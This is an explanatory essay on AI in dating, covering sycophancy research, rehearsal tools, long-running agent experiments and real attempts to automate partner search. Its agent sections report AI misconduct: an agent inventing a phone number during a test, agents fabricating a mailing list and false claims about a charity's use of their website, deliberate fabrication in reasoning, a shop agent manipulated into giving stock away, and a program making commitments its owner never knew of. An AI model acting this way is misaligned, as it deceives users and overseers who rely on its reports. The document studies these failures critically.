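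This doesn't prove that the advice was useless. It came from a single conversation with a 2024 model, and participants reported for themselves whether they had followed it. Good advice might also lead to a second date without changing scores on a depression questionnaire.

Another concern is that people who repeatedly discuss their relationships with AI may become less comfortable asking other people for advice. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a model for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. Over that time, they rated the model as increasingly useful and competent, and felt closer to it. The model had no information about some participants, a record of earlier sessions for others, and answers to a long questionnaire for the rest. Comfort with asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice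 fell in the first two groups but not in the questionnaire group. Every group used AI, so the trial can't show that AI caused the decline. Still, a dater who stopped asking his friends would lose advice from people who have seen how he behaves around others.

There is evidence that talking to a chatbot can help with a more modest goal, feeling better that same night. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people felt better after talking to a chatbot than after writing in a journal, especially when the topic was negative. This is compatible with the British trial, which compared talking about problems with a pleasant chat about hobbies. The benefit may not last. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared models that tried to build a relationship with their users with models that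 avoided it. The first kind left people in a better mood, by about 2.5 percentage points, but this benefit shrank over repeated sessions, and psychological health did not improve in the long term.

Studies lasting as long as a search for a partner are harder to run. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) ran two surveys, about a year apart, of people who used Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. But only 439 of the 1,182 participants completed the second survey, and participants chose for themselves whether to use chatbots, so some may have turned to a companion because their lives were getting worse. People who want company from a chatbot also differ from people who want help meeting someone.

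### When the model takes the user's side

Models tend to flatter their users and agree with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. On average, the models approved of what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, and the models took the poster's side in 51% of them.

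Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they chatted for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past, with a model set up to take their side or one set up not to. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair things.

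| Experiment | People | Effect of agreement on feeling right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants' messages to the other person included an apology or admission of fault 75% of the time after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an approving one. Neither a warmer tone nor knowing that the reply came from AI affected how right participants felt they were.

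The experiments had no neutral model, so agreement may have done less harm than these figures suggest, and disagreement may have done more good. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering model with a neutral one, with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the flattering model did not blame the other person more than users of the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing the other side. But when Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval. Avoiding flattery may therefore not be enough to change a user's mind, and an adviser may also have to raise the other person's point of view itself.

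Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those in the AI groups had 12 conversations with a version of GPT-4o that was flattering, neutral or challenging. The model tended to flatter by default, so the researchers used a second pass to remove approving phrases from the neutral version's replies. People who talked to the flattering version spent as much time with others as the neutral group did but were less satisfied with that time, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. The difference was a fifth of a standard deviation, and the researchers had picked topics on which flattery could do harm, such as a plan to end a friendship. Even so, this side effect is unwelcome for someone who wants to enjoy an evening with a stranger.

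Users like flattering models, so they don't avoid them. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated the agreeing replies as better and were about 13% more inclined to return. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

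### After a bad date

Suppose Adam comes home from a first date with Eve and tells the model that she was cold, asked him almost nothing and left at nine. The model could agree with him and reply that he deserves someone curious about him, that Eve probably isn't ready for a relationship, and that he should look for warmer women. This might all be true, but the model's only evidence is Adam's account.

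The model can also agree with him in less obvious ways. If Adam asks how to avoid cold women in future, it might give him a sensible list of warning signs without questioning whether Eve was cold. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues count suggestions that accept the user's framing as implicit agreement.

A more useful reply would start with questions about what Adam asked Eve, what he said after she answered, and when she went quiet. The model could then offer several explanations, for example that she was tired, she wasn't attracted to him, or he talked over her. It could suggest one thing to try next time, such as asking a follow-up question about what a woman tells him before he talks about himself. It should also note that this date ended early.

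The note is worth keeping because a single bad date is weak evidence. If the chance that a first date leads to a lasting relationship is 4%, then 24 out of 25 dates come to nothing even when nobody does anything wrong. If a quarter of first dates end early for a man with no bad habits, and half do for a man who talks over people, then one early ending is only twice as likely for the man with the bad habit, but four early endings in five dates are about 11 times as likely. A model that blamed Adam after every date would be as uninformative as one that always blamed the woman, because its verdict would not depend on what had happened.

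Suppose Adam does talk over people, and this cuts his chance of finding a lasting partner from 4% to 2% per date. If the model's replies agree with him for six months, he keeps the habit, and his chance over 26 weekly dates is 41%. If the model's questions help him notice the habit after five dates and he drops it, his chance is about 62%.

Replies that agree with Adam would also narrow his search. After his bad date with Eve, he avoids reserved women, and after the next bad date he avoids lawyers. If he adds one such rule every two weeks and each excludes a tenth of the remaining women, only about a quarter are left after 26 weeks. Each rule is based on one evening, so there is little reason to expect the women who are left to suit him better. If the same model also picks profiles for him, it can apply the rules as filters, so he will never meet the women who might have proved them wrong.

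### Asking for the other side, and training against flattery

To reduce flattery, the AI Security Institute has suggested that users turn statements into questions, because more emphatic statements draw more flattery, according to Malwarebytes' *Asking AI for personal advice is a bad idea, Stanford study shows* (2026). Adam could ask why a first date might end early instead of announcing that Eve was cold. He could also ask how Eve might describe the evening, which seems sensible because Cheng and colleagues found that agreeing replies were less likely to consider the other person's perspective. But the model has to construct Eve's version from Adam's account, so the answer can remind him that she had her own view of the evening but can't establish what it was.

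These techniques also require a user who wants to hear criticism, and many people don't after a rejection. That makes the developer's training of the model more important. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic analysed 37,657 guidance conversations with Claude from March and April 2026. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged and gave only deserved praise. It found flattery in 9% of all the conversations and 25% of those about relationships, according to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. This is lower than the 51% in the study by Cheng and colleagues, but that study used only cases in which people thought the user was wrong, whereas many ordinary conversations give a model nothing to object to.

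Anthropic says this happens because Claude hears only one side of the story and users argue with it. Kerns notes in *Selling Sycophancy* that users argued in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% of conversations in general. The company wrote artificial examples of such situations and trained Claude Opus 4.7 on them. It then had the new model write the next reply in real conversations where earlier versions had flattered the user. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 flattered users half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and that flattery also fell in other areas.

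That is a demanding test, because the model has to change course in the middle of a conversation. But it does not show that the 25% rate in everyday use has halved, and Anthropic trained the model and designed the test. The grades are also for what the model writes, not for what happens to a dater afterwards, which is what he cares about. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who talked to the neutral or challenging model were in no better a mood at the end than those who talked to the flattering one. None of these trials counted second dates or new relationships, so honest advice could still help with those.

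### Practising conversation

A model can also help the user rehearse. This avoids part of the problem with his account, because the model can respond to what he says instead of relying on his memory of it.

Most of the research concerns social anxiety, which therapists often treat with exposure, in which patients gradually and repeatedly face what they fear. *VChatter* (Zhang, Tsang and Peng, 2025) describes a system in which language models simulate this therapy. Ten people used it for six days, and the researchers report that it helped to reduce their anxiety, feelings of isolation and avoidance of social situations. In *Explore LLM-enabled Tools to Facilitate Imaginal Exposure Exercises for Social Anxiety* (Wang and Hong, 2026), a model wrote personalised scenes for people to imagine, such as a conversation they dreaded. Nineteen people with symptoms of social anxiety and five therapists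 tried it. They found it helpful for preparing, though they wanted more continuity and more control over the scenes. Both studies show that people will use such tools, but neither can show how much the practice itself helped, because both had few participants and the VChatter study had no control group.

Researchers have run controlled trials of chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question their thoughts and change their habits. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviews 14 studies and finds that depressive symptoms consistently fell in the short term, while results for anxiety were mixed. In one trial, students who used the chatbot Woebot for two weeks became less depressed than students who received only information. The difference was about 0.44 standard deviations,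 so the average Woebot user did better than roughly two-thirds of the comparison group. Anxiety did not differ between the two groups, but students who used another chatbot, Tess, for two to four weeks reported less depression and less anxiety.

These programs were built for treatment, so the results don't apply to asking a general chatbot about a date. People with an anxiety disorder also have better-established options. Online therapy guided by a human works for social anxiety disorder, according to *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026). The paper's trial of 263 adults compares human feedback with AI-written feedback, but psychologists reviewed the AI's text, so it tests supervised AI, not a chatbot someone uses alone.

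Practice could help a nervous user even if it never made him more charming. If it gave him the courage to go on a first date every week instead of every two weeks, it would help him as much as an agent that found him twice as many women willing to meet him.

If Adam also wants to become better company, he needs a practice partner that can act bored. A model that responded to every story with enthusiasm would let him dominate the conversation. A better one would give short answers when he stopped asking questions, and afterwards show him where a real woman might have started to lose interest.

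## Keeping a social project going for weeks

Finding a partner takes months. Over that time, an agent has to remember what each match said, wait for replies without pestering anyone, and notice when its approach isn't working. Automatically graded tests rarely last that long, so the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers gave agents a goal that depended on strangers and observed the agents for days or weeks.

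### One long task in the real world

*Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) calls such an experiment an open-world evaluation. Researchers give an agent one or a few real tasks that would each take a person days or weeks. They judge the result mainly by reading the log of what the agent did and wrote. They may step in when the agent meets an obstacle that has little to do with the skill they are testing, such as a CAPTCHA.

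Benchmarks can make agents look better than they are, because developers can train models on the same sort of tightly specified task, and scores can then rise faster than the ability to do messier work. They can also make agents look worse, because one CAPTCHA may end a task that the agent could otherwise have finished. In an open-world evaluation, a person solves the CAPTCHA and the agent continues. Researchers can also spend a thousand dollars or more on a single attempt, which shows what agents can do at their best before everyone can afford to use them that way.

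Kapoor and colleagues also describe the limits of these tests. Nobody can repeat one exactly, because the internet and the people on it keep changing. Two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents, so the tests can't rank models. Judging the result may require an expert, and a log can be far too long to read in full. An agent may also succeed because it found a ready-made answer online. The more people help an agent, the harder it is to tell what it achieved itself.

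An unreliable agent can also produce a success worth announcing. If an agent succeeds at a task one time in five and ten teams each run it once, there is an 89% chance that at least one team sees it succeed.

### Ten days of waiting for Apple

Kapoor and colleagues run CRUX, a project for doing such tests regularly. In the first test, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The researchers were less interested in the programming than in the forms, certificates, privacy policy and Apple's review, which the agent didn't control. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a program that lets a model operate a computer for long periods.

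The agent built and submitted a breathing exercise app in 45 minutes, for about $25. Apple then took ten days to approve it, and the agent checked the app's status every five minutes. Those nearly 2,900 checks cost about 34 cents each on average and brought the total to about $1,000. A dating agent would also spend most of its time waiting for other people. At the same rate, six months of checking for replies would cost about $17,500, or a third of the Reddit user's budget. Checking once an hour would cut this to about $1,500, and software that ran the model only when a message arrived would cost even less.

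The agent made two errors. It couldn't find login details that the researchers had given it earlier, so a person had to help. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for the real one. Apple approved the app, and the researchers discovered the false number only when they reread the log. They had told the agent that this was a test, which may be why it invented the number.

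People spent about eight hours setting up the agent and stepped in four more times for reasons that were not the agent's fault, such as a login step that Apple reserves for humans and a crash of the OpenClaw software. Otherwise the agent did the work itself. But Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the test doesn't show how the agent would have handled any. Apple also has to review every app submitted, whereas a match doesn't have to reply.

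### Two events in San Francisco

The AI Village resembles dating more closely because its agents have asked strangers to give up an evening. AI Digest, a group that tracks what AI can do, started the project in April 2025. Several agents pursue goals that the staff set, and the public watches online. Each agent has its own computer, and they all share a group chat. Twice the goal has been to hold an in-person event.

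| | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.6 |
| Preparation | 26 days | 6 days |
| Budget | None | $1,000 |
| Human organiser | A volunteer who offered the day before | An experienced organiser, for a week |
| Place | A public park | A rented venue |
| Sign-ups | 8 two days before | More than 70 |
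| Attendance | 23 | 15 |

The 2025 attendance figure is well supported. AI Digest's staff-written *Season 2 Recap* gives 23. *PRIMARY HOPE*, an account of the evening by Larissa Schiavo, the volunteer who read the agents' story aloud, mentions "20-odd" people in one place and about 25 in another. The length of the project is less clear. The recap gives 26 days, but AI Digest's timeline, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), gives 33. The timeline counts calendar days, and the recap probably counts only the days on which the agents ran. They ran for two hours a day, so they worked for about 50 hours in all. The timeline lists 36 hours for the 2026 event, so the second group was less rushed than the dates suggest.

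The 2026 figures for sign-ups and attendance are less certain. Both come from a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6 in AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026), which warns that the summary may contain mistakes. The staff's opening message there confirms the budget and the organiser, but it was sent before the event, so it can't confirm who came. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* lists a staff-written story about the 2025 event but none devoted to the 2026 one. However, a model also summarised the 2025 event, and its count of about 25 people was close to the staff's 23, so the true figure for 2026 is probably near 15.

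If these numbers are right, only about one in five people who signed up came. Signing up took a few clicks, much like matching on a dating app, so sign-ups didn't predict attendance well. An agent that reported 70 sign-ups to its user halfway through the week would have been accurate, but it would have misled the user about how many people to expect.

### How much of the events was human work

The agents of 2025 aimed to bring 100 people to their event. They wrote the story, made the slides and advertised it on Twitter, but they couldn't find a venue. They sent eight emails to venues in 26 days, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 negotiated with one before learning that it cost $7,500, which the agents didn't have. The staff eventually told them to give up and choose a park, and supplied someone to stream the event. Viewers in the chat helped with CAPTCHAs and told the agents that the sign-up form was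 broken. Schiavo brought a laptop and an internet connection, and she already knew most of the people who came.

The agents of 2026 had a venue, a date and a sign-up page by the middle of the first afternoon. Finding a venue had held up the earlier agents for weeks, but this time Schiavo, who was now the organiser, offered the agents two venues and signed the rental agreement herself. The faster start therefore doesn't show that the models had greatly improved. Schiavo also did the shopping, collected the printing and ran the evening.

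The newer agents handled details better. Opus 4.8 noticed that the venue's address was wrong before it reached every flyer. Claude Fable 5, which joined on the second day, reviewed the materials from a shy guest's point of view and found an activity that would have left such a guest stuck. Then Anthropic suspended Fable 5 worldwide, which also affected the Reddit user, and the other agents had to run the event without it. They managed because Fable 5 had already finished most of its work and left it in shared files. Users who rely on one model for six months should keep their records where another model can read them.

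Attendance fell from 23 to 15, but the earlier agents had a month to advertise and could talk to the public in the chat, and an event organised by AI was more of a novelty in 2025. The drop therefore doesn't show that newer models are worse at attracting people.

### More capable agents, less money

The AI Village's fundraisers have the same problem. In 2025 the agents raised about $2,000 for charity. In 2026, newer and more capable agents raised $510 in a similar number of hours. The totals depend on so few people that one generous donor could have changed the result. Partway through, Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the agents, announced that they had raised $115 for Doctors Without Borders from three supporters.

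In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) attributes the drop mainly to a smaller and less excited audience. Most of the money in 2025 came from people following the agents' progress. In 2026 the chat was closed to the public, so nobody could encourage or help the agents, and AI agents had become common at work. Tekofsky considers the newer agents' work more impressive because they produced several websites, a quiz and a promotional video.

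But the newer agents also aimed most of their promotion at the wrong audience, other AI agents. On ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. On Twitter, GPT-5.4 gained barely ten followers, whereas Sonnet 3.7 had gained hundreds the year before. Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, found in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the agents put more effort into proving that the donation links were genuine than into reaching donors. This was partly excusable, because their rules barred them from contacting strangers who hadn't asked to hear from them.

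The staff introduced those rules because, in late 2025, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and others. Most of the messages contained false claims, and only dozens arrived because most of the addresses didn't exist. A dating agent wouldn't need quite the same rules, since people join dating apps to hear from strangers. The staff's rules changed how the agents could reach people, so a comparison between the two fundraisers partly measures that change.

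Agents can get some cooperation from people without help in the chat. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, reports that after the staff closed the chat, one agent gained 98 newsletter subscribers in a week and a group of agents recruited 39 people for an experiment. The group forgot to include a control condition, so the experiment couldn't answer its question. Tekofsky describes this work as almost fully autonomous, but adds that the audience and customers often came from the Village's own viewers, who had come to watch AI agents. People on a dating app are there to meet a partner and may be less willing to deal with an agent. The Fledge.Love survey found that few people want to meet a match's agent before meeting the match.

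### From an office fridge to a shop with staff

Anthropic and Andon Labs have been running shops with agents since 2025, and success is easier to measure in these experiments because they involve money. According to Kapoor and colleagues' summary of the project, the first agent, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran the store in Anthropic's office and lost nearly all its revenue through poor planning, invented facts and excessive discounts. In the second phase, newer models ran shops in several places, and Anthropic reported a profit each week. Staff at the Wall Street Journal then tested one of these agents and talked it into giving everything away.

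In the third phase, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna a real shop in San Francisco. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it also made scheduling mistakes and placed large orders for products the shop didn't need. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that these included candles. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely.

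People still do the physical work. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants who greet customers and restock the shelves while Luna handles stock, prices and suppliers. Fortune (2026) reports that by June 2026 Andon Labs also had a café, where a lead agent directed other agents and hired a barista after phone interviews.

Hiring is the closest these agents come to finding someone a partner, because the other person also has to say yes. But an applicant can accept the job without trusting Luna, because Andon Labs legally employs the shop's two full-time workers and guarantees their pay. Nobody can give a woman a similar guarantee about a date, so she has to rely on what the agent has told her about the man.

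### Memory that loses its doubts

One of the most damaging recurring failures in these records comes from how agents remember. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Kozobarich describes how the AI Village deals with this. After 40 actions, an agent writes down what to keep. When its notes grow too long, it replaces them with a summary and starts the next session from that.

Summaries tend to keep conclusions and drop the doubts about them. Suppose each rewrite of a summary has a 95% chance of keeping the word "probably" next to a guess. After 30 rewrites, there is a 21% chance that the word is still there (0.95^30). Without it, the agent treats the guess as a fact. A dating agent might note that Fay is probably free on Saturday, and a few weeks later its notes might list a date she never agreed to.

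The AI Village's best-known case began when o3, an OpenAI model, invented a mailing list of 93 people for the 2025 event. It told Sonnet 3.7 to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. All four agents then recorded the list in their notes and searched for it for four days, although several people told them it had never existed. At two hours a day, the search took about eight hours of a 50-hour project.

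Newer models invent fewer resources of this kind. Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.2 had shown no sign of o3's habit of making up a phone or a budget. But newer models still distort their own notes when they summarize them. In 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that agents were repeating themselves on some discussion threads, and made a note to avoid those threads. When it condensed its notes, it turned this into a warning about "context collapse within the simulation".

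Better storage could help more than a better model here. On a dating app, Fay's original message stays in the conversation, so the software could require the agent to reread it before booking a table. Access to the record isn't enough, because the AI Village's agents can search their full history, but Kozobarich found that they rarely use the lessons in it.

### Reports of things that did not happen

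An agent can also give other people false information, as Opus 4.6 did with the phone number. In the most elaborate case, from the emails of late 2025, the agents had built a website that helped people check which benefits they could claim, and they offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automatic, refusal. The agents recorded it as evidence that their website was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other charities that Heifer's teams used the website to check more than 100 million people and had cut their screening time by 90%.

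Something similar could happen in dating. Dina writes that she is busy this month but wishes Adam luck. The agent records this as a friendly reply, later describes her as interested, and keeps writing to her. Dina concludes that Adam won't accept a refusal, but he reads only the agent's weekly report and thinks the search is going well.

AI Digest looked for deliberate deception in 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning. It found 64 cases, about one in 1,700, in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so. Agents also made false claims without any such sign, so a user can't rely on software that searches an agent's reasoning for dishonest intentions. It would be better to compare an agent's reports with the messages themselves.

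Tekofsky found that agents from late 2025 were more truthful than those from early in the year, yet the Heifer claims date from those later months, and the false phone number came from a model released in 2026. Newer models seem to make things up less often, but some of their false claims still get past everyone who might have stopped them.

### Silence at the wrong moment

The agents' timing was also poor at both events. The day before the 2025 event, Sonnet 3.7 replied to Schiavo's offer of help within 15 minutes. When she hadn't answered after 17 minutes, the agents considered sending an urgent reminder. She then sent three emails and got no reply for more than 27 hours, because the agents were offline. The slides she was supposed to read aloud reached her 52 minutes before the scheduled start.

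The schedule the staff had set caused that silence. The delays in 2026 had more to do with the agents. According to the machine-written summary, Opus 4.8 was condensing its notes when Schiavo cued it to welcome the guests, and it took 69 seconds to respond. After Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, missed its turn twice, Schiavo suggested that the others improvise.

Newer models stall less in ordinary work. Tekofsky recalls that GPT-4o kept going idle in 2025 and says GPT-5.4 no longer has that problem. A minute's delay wouldn't matter in a text conversation, where a slightly slower reply might even seem more natural, but it would matter to a user standing outside a closed restaurant who needed another table. Developers could prevent much of this delay by stopping agents from condensing their notes while someone is waiting, as Kimi proposed afterwards.

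### Busywork

An open-ended task has no exact end point, so an agent has to find its own signs of progress, and it often chooses ones it can produce without anyone else. Early in the project, o3 neglected its goals to work on spreadsheets. In another case, where agents could ask humans to do physical tasks, Opus 4 proposed art visible from a satellite. Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced this to a scavenger hunt, but within five minutes the agents had expanded the hunt into buried time capsules around the world, environmental sensors and activities across 24 time zones.

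This failure has mostly changed form rather than disappeared. Tekofsky found that late-2025 agents stayed on task longer but often became less effective after doing the most obvious things. A faster model can produce more useful work and also more busywork. Opus 4.5 completed 15 chess matches in a tournament in which Sonnet 3.7 completed 8. But in the 2026 fundraiser, GPT-5.4 repeatedly searched the Village's history to see what everyone was doing, and Opus wrote an enormous number of comments.

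Agents can also stop too early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once quit 80 minutes before the end of its session, after promising several times to make progress. The AI Village added automatic reminders for idle agents, but these can encourage busywork when the agents should wait.

Within a week or so, a dating agent would have improved the profile, set the filters and written to the first matches. With the obvious work done, it could easily fill its time with compatibility reports and new versions of the profile. A user can guard against this by judging the agent on something that requires another person's agreement, such as second dates, and by letting it do nothing on days when nobody has written.

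### Giving in to pressure

The shop experiments show most clearly that an agent can do well on average and still have a weakness. An agent that made a profit with ordinary customers gave away its stock when journalists tried to manipulate it. Members of the public also distracted the agents in the 2025 event by asking for emails about budgies and a campaign to liberate AI.

It is hard to tell how much newer models have improved. The second shop used newer models than the first and still gave in. In the AI Village, the public distracted the agents less after the staff closed the chat, but that doesn't show whether the agents got better at ignoring distractions. Kozobarich also describes a study in which agents correctly rejected a suspicious request, but for a bad reason. They had all relied on the same sign of identity, which an attacker could have faked, and they treated their agreement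 as independent confirmation.

A dating agent can't close the chat, because talking to strangers is its job. Most matches wouldn't try to manipulate it, but a fraudster would, and could try different stories on thousands of agents until one worked. The user can limit the damage by keeping his bank details, home address and private photographs where the agent can't access them, so that no stranger can persuade it to give them away.

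## Attempts at the whole task by users and companies

A few people and companies have tried to automate the search for a partner from the first profile to the first date. The evidence on the attempts below consists of users' own stories, journalists' experiments and companies' published figures about their products, and none of the attempts was a controlled trial.

### An engagement in Moscow

The best-known success is Aleksandr Zhadan's, which he made public on X at the end of January 2024. He had been swiping on Tinder by hand without result. According to Perchatkin's *Of course, she was shocked*, he began building a program on OpenAI's models in the summer of 2022. It went through more than 14,000 profiles and selected just over 5,000. Much of this selection followed fixed rules. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian IT developer finds future bride on Tinder using AI* (2024) describes a script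 that rejected profiles that had fewer than two photos or included a zodiac sign, religious references or pro-war statements. The program then chatted with the remaining women and put dates in his calendar.

Zhadan still did a lot himself. According to Oddity Central, he spent about 120 hours feeding the program his old conversations, adding checks on its replies and supervising it. The average user, who swipes for six hours a week, would take about 20 weeks to spend that long swiping. He also paid about $2,000, went on all the dates, and told Perchatkin that he always answered the chat himself at important emotional moments.

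The program made mistakes that affected the women it wrote to. It invited one to Bitsa Park, a Moscow forest where a serial killer had left his victims. It promised another that Zhadan would bring chocolate and flowers, but he brought neither because he didn't know about the promise. It arranged a date with a third without telling him, and she waited for more than an hour and a half. The last two mistakes happened because the program didn't tell its owner what it had agreed to in his name, so better writing would not have prevented them.

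Zhadan matched with Karina Vyalshakaeva in December 2022. She told Gizmodo that she was talking to the program for the first few months of the relationship. After a few dates in person, Zhadan stopped it from writing to other women and gradually took over the conversation with her, until the program only advised him. It later suggested that he propose, which he first took for an error because he had never told it he wanted to marry. He proposed, and she accepted. When Gizmodo's article appeared, they had been together for more than a year and were still planning the wedding, although the story is usually told as one about a man who found his wife.

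The accounts differ on other points too. Gizmodo and Perchatkin put the number of dates at about 100, while Novaya Gazeta Europe puts it at 12. The lower figure may cover only one version of the program, since Zhadan rebuilt it several times. Gizmodo reports that Vyalshakaeva learned about the program a few months into the relationship, but Deccan Herald reports that she found out only when the couple applied to the registry office. These two accounts also differ on whether she was shocked or calm.

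The number of dates affects how much of a success can be attributed to the program's choice of matches. If each first date has a 1% chance of leading to a lasting relationship, a man who goes on 100 of them has a 63% chance of finding a partner, and the program would have helped mainly by arranging so many dates. With 12 dates his chance would be only 11%, so if he found a partner, either the program (or its filters) picked unusually suitable women or he was lucky.

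The evidence for the relationship is fairly solid, since two people vouch for it, including the woman the program had misled. The counts of profiles, conversations and dates come only from Zhadan, who had a reason to make the story impressive. He was already known in Russia for a thesis written with ChatGPT, and he now works as an influencer who presents himself as an AI expert. His case is a single success, and it would be hard to copy. He told Perchatkin that he had improvised the program and made it only for himself.

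### Agents on a dating site of their own

In 2026, people could have an agent search for a partner without building anything themselves. An AFP report in The Standard describes MoltMatch, a dating site where OpenClaw agents swipe and message each other on behalf of their owners. One owner, Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, had told his agent to join Moltbook, a social network for agents, and other platforms because he wanted to see what it could do. The agent opened a dating profile for him and began screening women.

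The agent had a vague instruction and guessed instead of asking. The guess was partly right, since Luo told AFP that he was looking for love. But he didn't recognise himself in the profile, which presented him as someone who takes people on midnight rides to look at the city lights. He had no matches when AFP spoke to him.

The third most wanted profile on the version of the site run by Nectar AI belonged to "June Wu". AFP traced the photographs to June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia, who had no AI agent, used no dating apps and had not agreed to the profile. She felt "very vulnerable" and wanted it removed. Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, thinks a human probably linked an agent to a fake X account that already used her pictures. If so, the agent's part was to keep the false profile active and collect matches for it without further effort from anyone.

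"June Wu" ranked third with nine matches, so the site was not bringing many people together. A match meant only that two agents had approved each other, and neither owner had to have seen the other's profile. AFP does not report any dates that came from the site. Its evidence for the two failures is good, because reporters spoke to both people affected, but it does not show how common such failures are.

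### Journalists who tried it on themselves

Reporters have less reason than founders to describe a product as a success. *Are A.I. Clones the Future of Dating?* (Tan, 2024) describes the most thorough trial. Tan, a New York Times reporter who was 26, single and living in San Francisco, used both clones, which talk in the user's place, and coaches, which suggest what to write.

On an app called Volar, Tan's clone went on text "dates" with other people's clones and could contact hundreds of profiles a week. It developed tastes he didn't have, and when he retrained it on his favourite novels, it began to mention a recent trip to Japan that he had never taken, much as the Pixel Societies twin invented facts about a WIRED reporter. He found that these conversations rarely helped him understand the person behind the other clone.

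The coaching apps did a little better. Tan showed texts he had exchanged with a woman to two characters in the app Amori and asked whether she liked him. One said the messages weren't obviously romantic, and the other said they definitely had romantic undertones. He had described the same situation to both, so the difference came from the personality he had picked from a menu. For over a month, he let the app Rizz write his replies to women who had answered a question on his profile about karaoke. He sent whatever it produced and went on a few real dates. He doesn't say how many he would have had with his own replies. He was usually embarrassed to tell his dates about the app.

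Tan concluded that AI had done little for his dating life. By the time he published, Volar had shut down and Ice, the other clone app he tried, had closed to the public. Both ran on models that are now two years old. A newer model would probably be less dull and repeat fewer catchphrases, but it would still have only the information that two strangers had given their apps, which was the more serious problem.

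Later trials have been smaller. A writer for Dazed let the app Amata arrange a date, had a lovely evening with a man but felt only friendship for him, and then deleted the app. The writer didn't blame the matchmaker, which is reasonable because most first dates end without romance, whoever arranges them. For Axios' *AI wants to be your wingman* (2026), a reporter phoned an AI matchmaker called Joey, which asked when she had got up that day and how often she had talked to her family that week. She was engaged and declined to be matched, so she tested only the interview.

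Reporters who try a service for an article go on a few dates and then stop. Even if the service gave every user a good chance of finding a partner within a year, most trials this short would end with the reporter still single. These trials are therefore better evidence of what a product does than of how often it works.

### What the AI matchmakers take over

Most companies now sell something more modest than Zhadan's program. The table covers three start-ups and two features of established apps.

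| Service | What the model decides | What people decide | Outcome the company gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Whom to introduce, after a voice interview | Whether to pay $15 and meet | 80% of introductions in a test led to dates |
| Ditto | Whom to introduce; it also plans the date | Whether to go | 12,000 dates; 92% wanted a second |
| Overtone | Which few people to introduce, and why | Whether to meet, and whether there is chemistry | None yet |
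| Bumble's assistant, Bee | Which two people fit, and why | What Bee may share; every message | "More relevant matches", without a number |
| Tinder's Chemistry | Which few profiles to show each day | Whom to like and what to write | "More compatible matches", without a number |

In all five cases, the model chooses the match and people do everything else. This avoids most of the problem of recipients not wanting to hear from an agent. But the companies have automated the step with the weakest evidence behind it, since questionnaires filled in beforehand predicted essentially none of the attraction specific to a pair. Their case depends on longer interviews or better models predicting that attraction better than questionnaires did.

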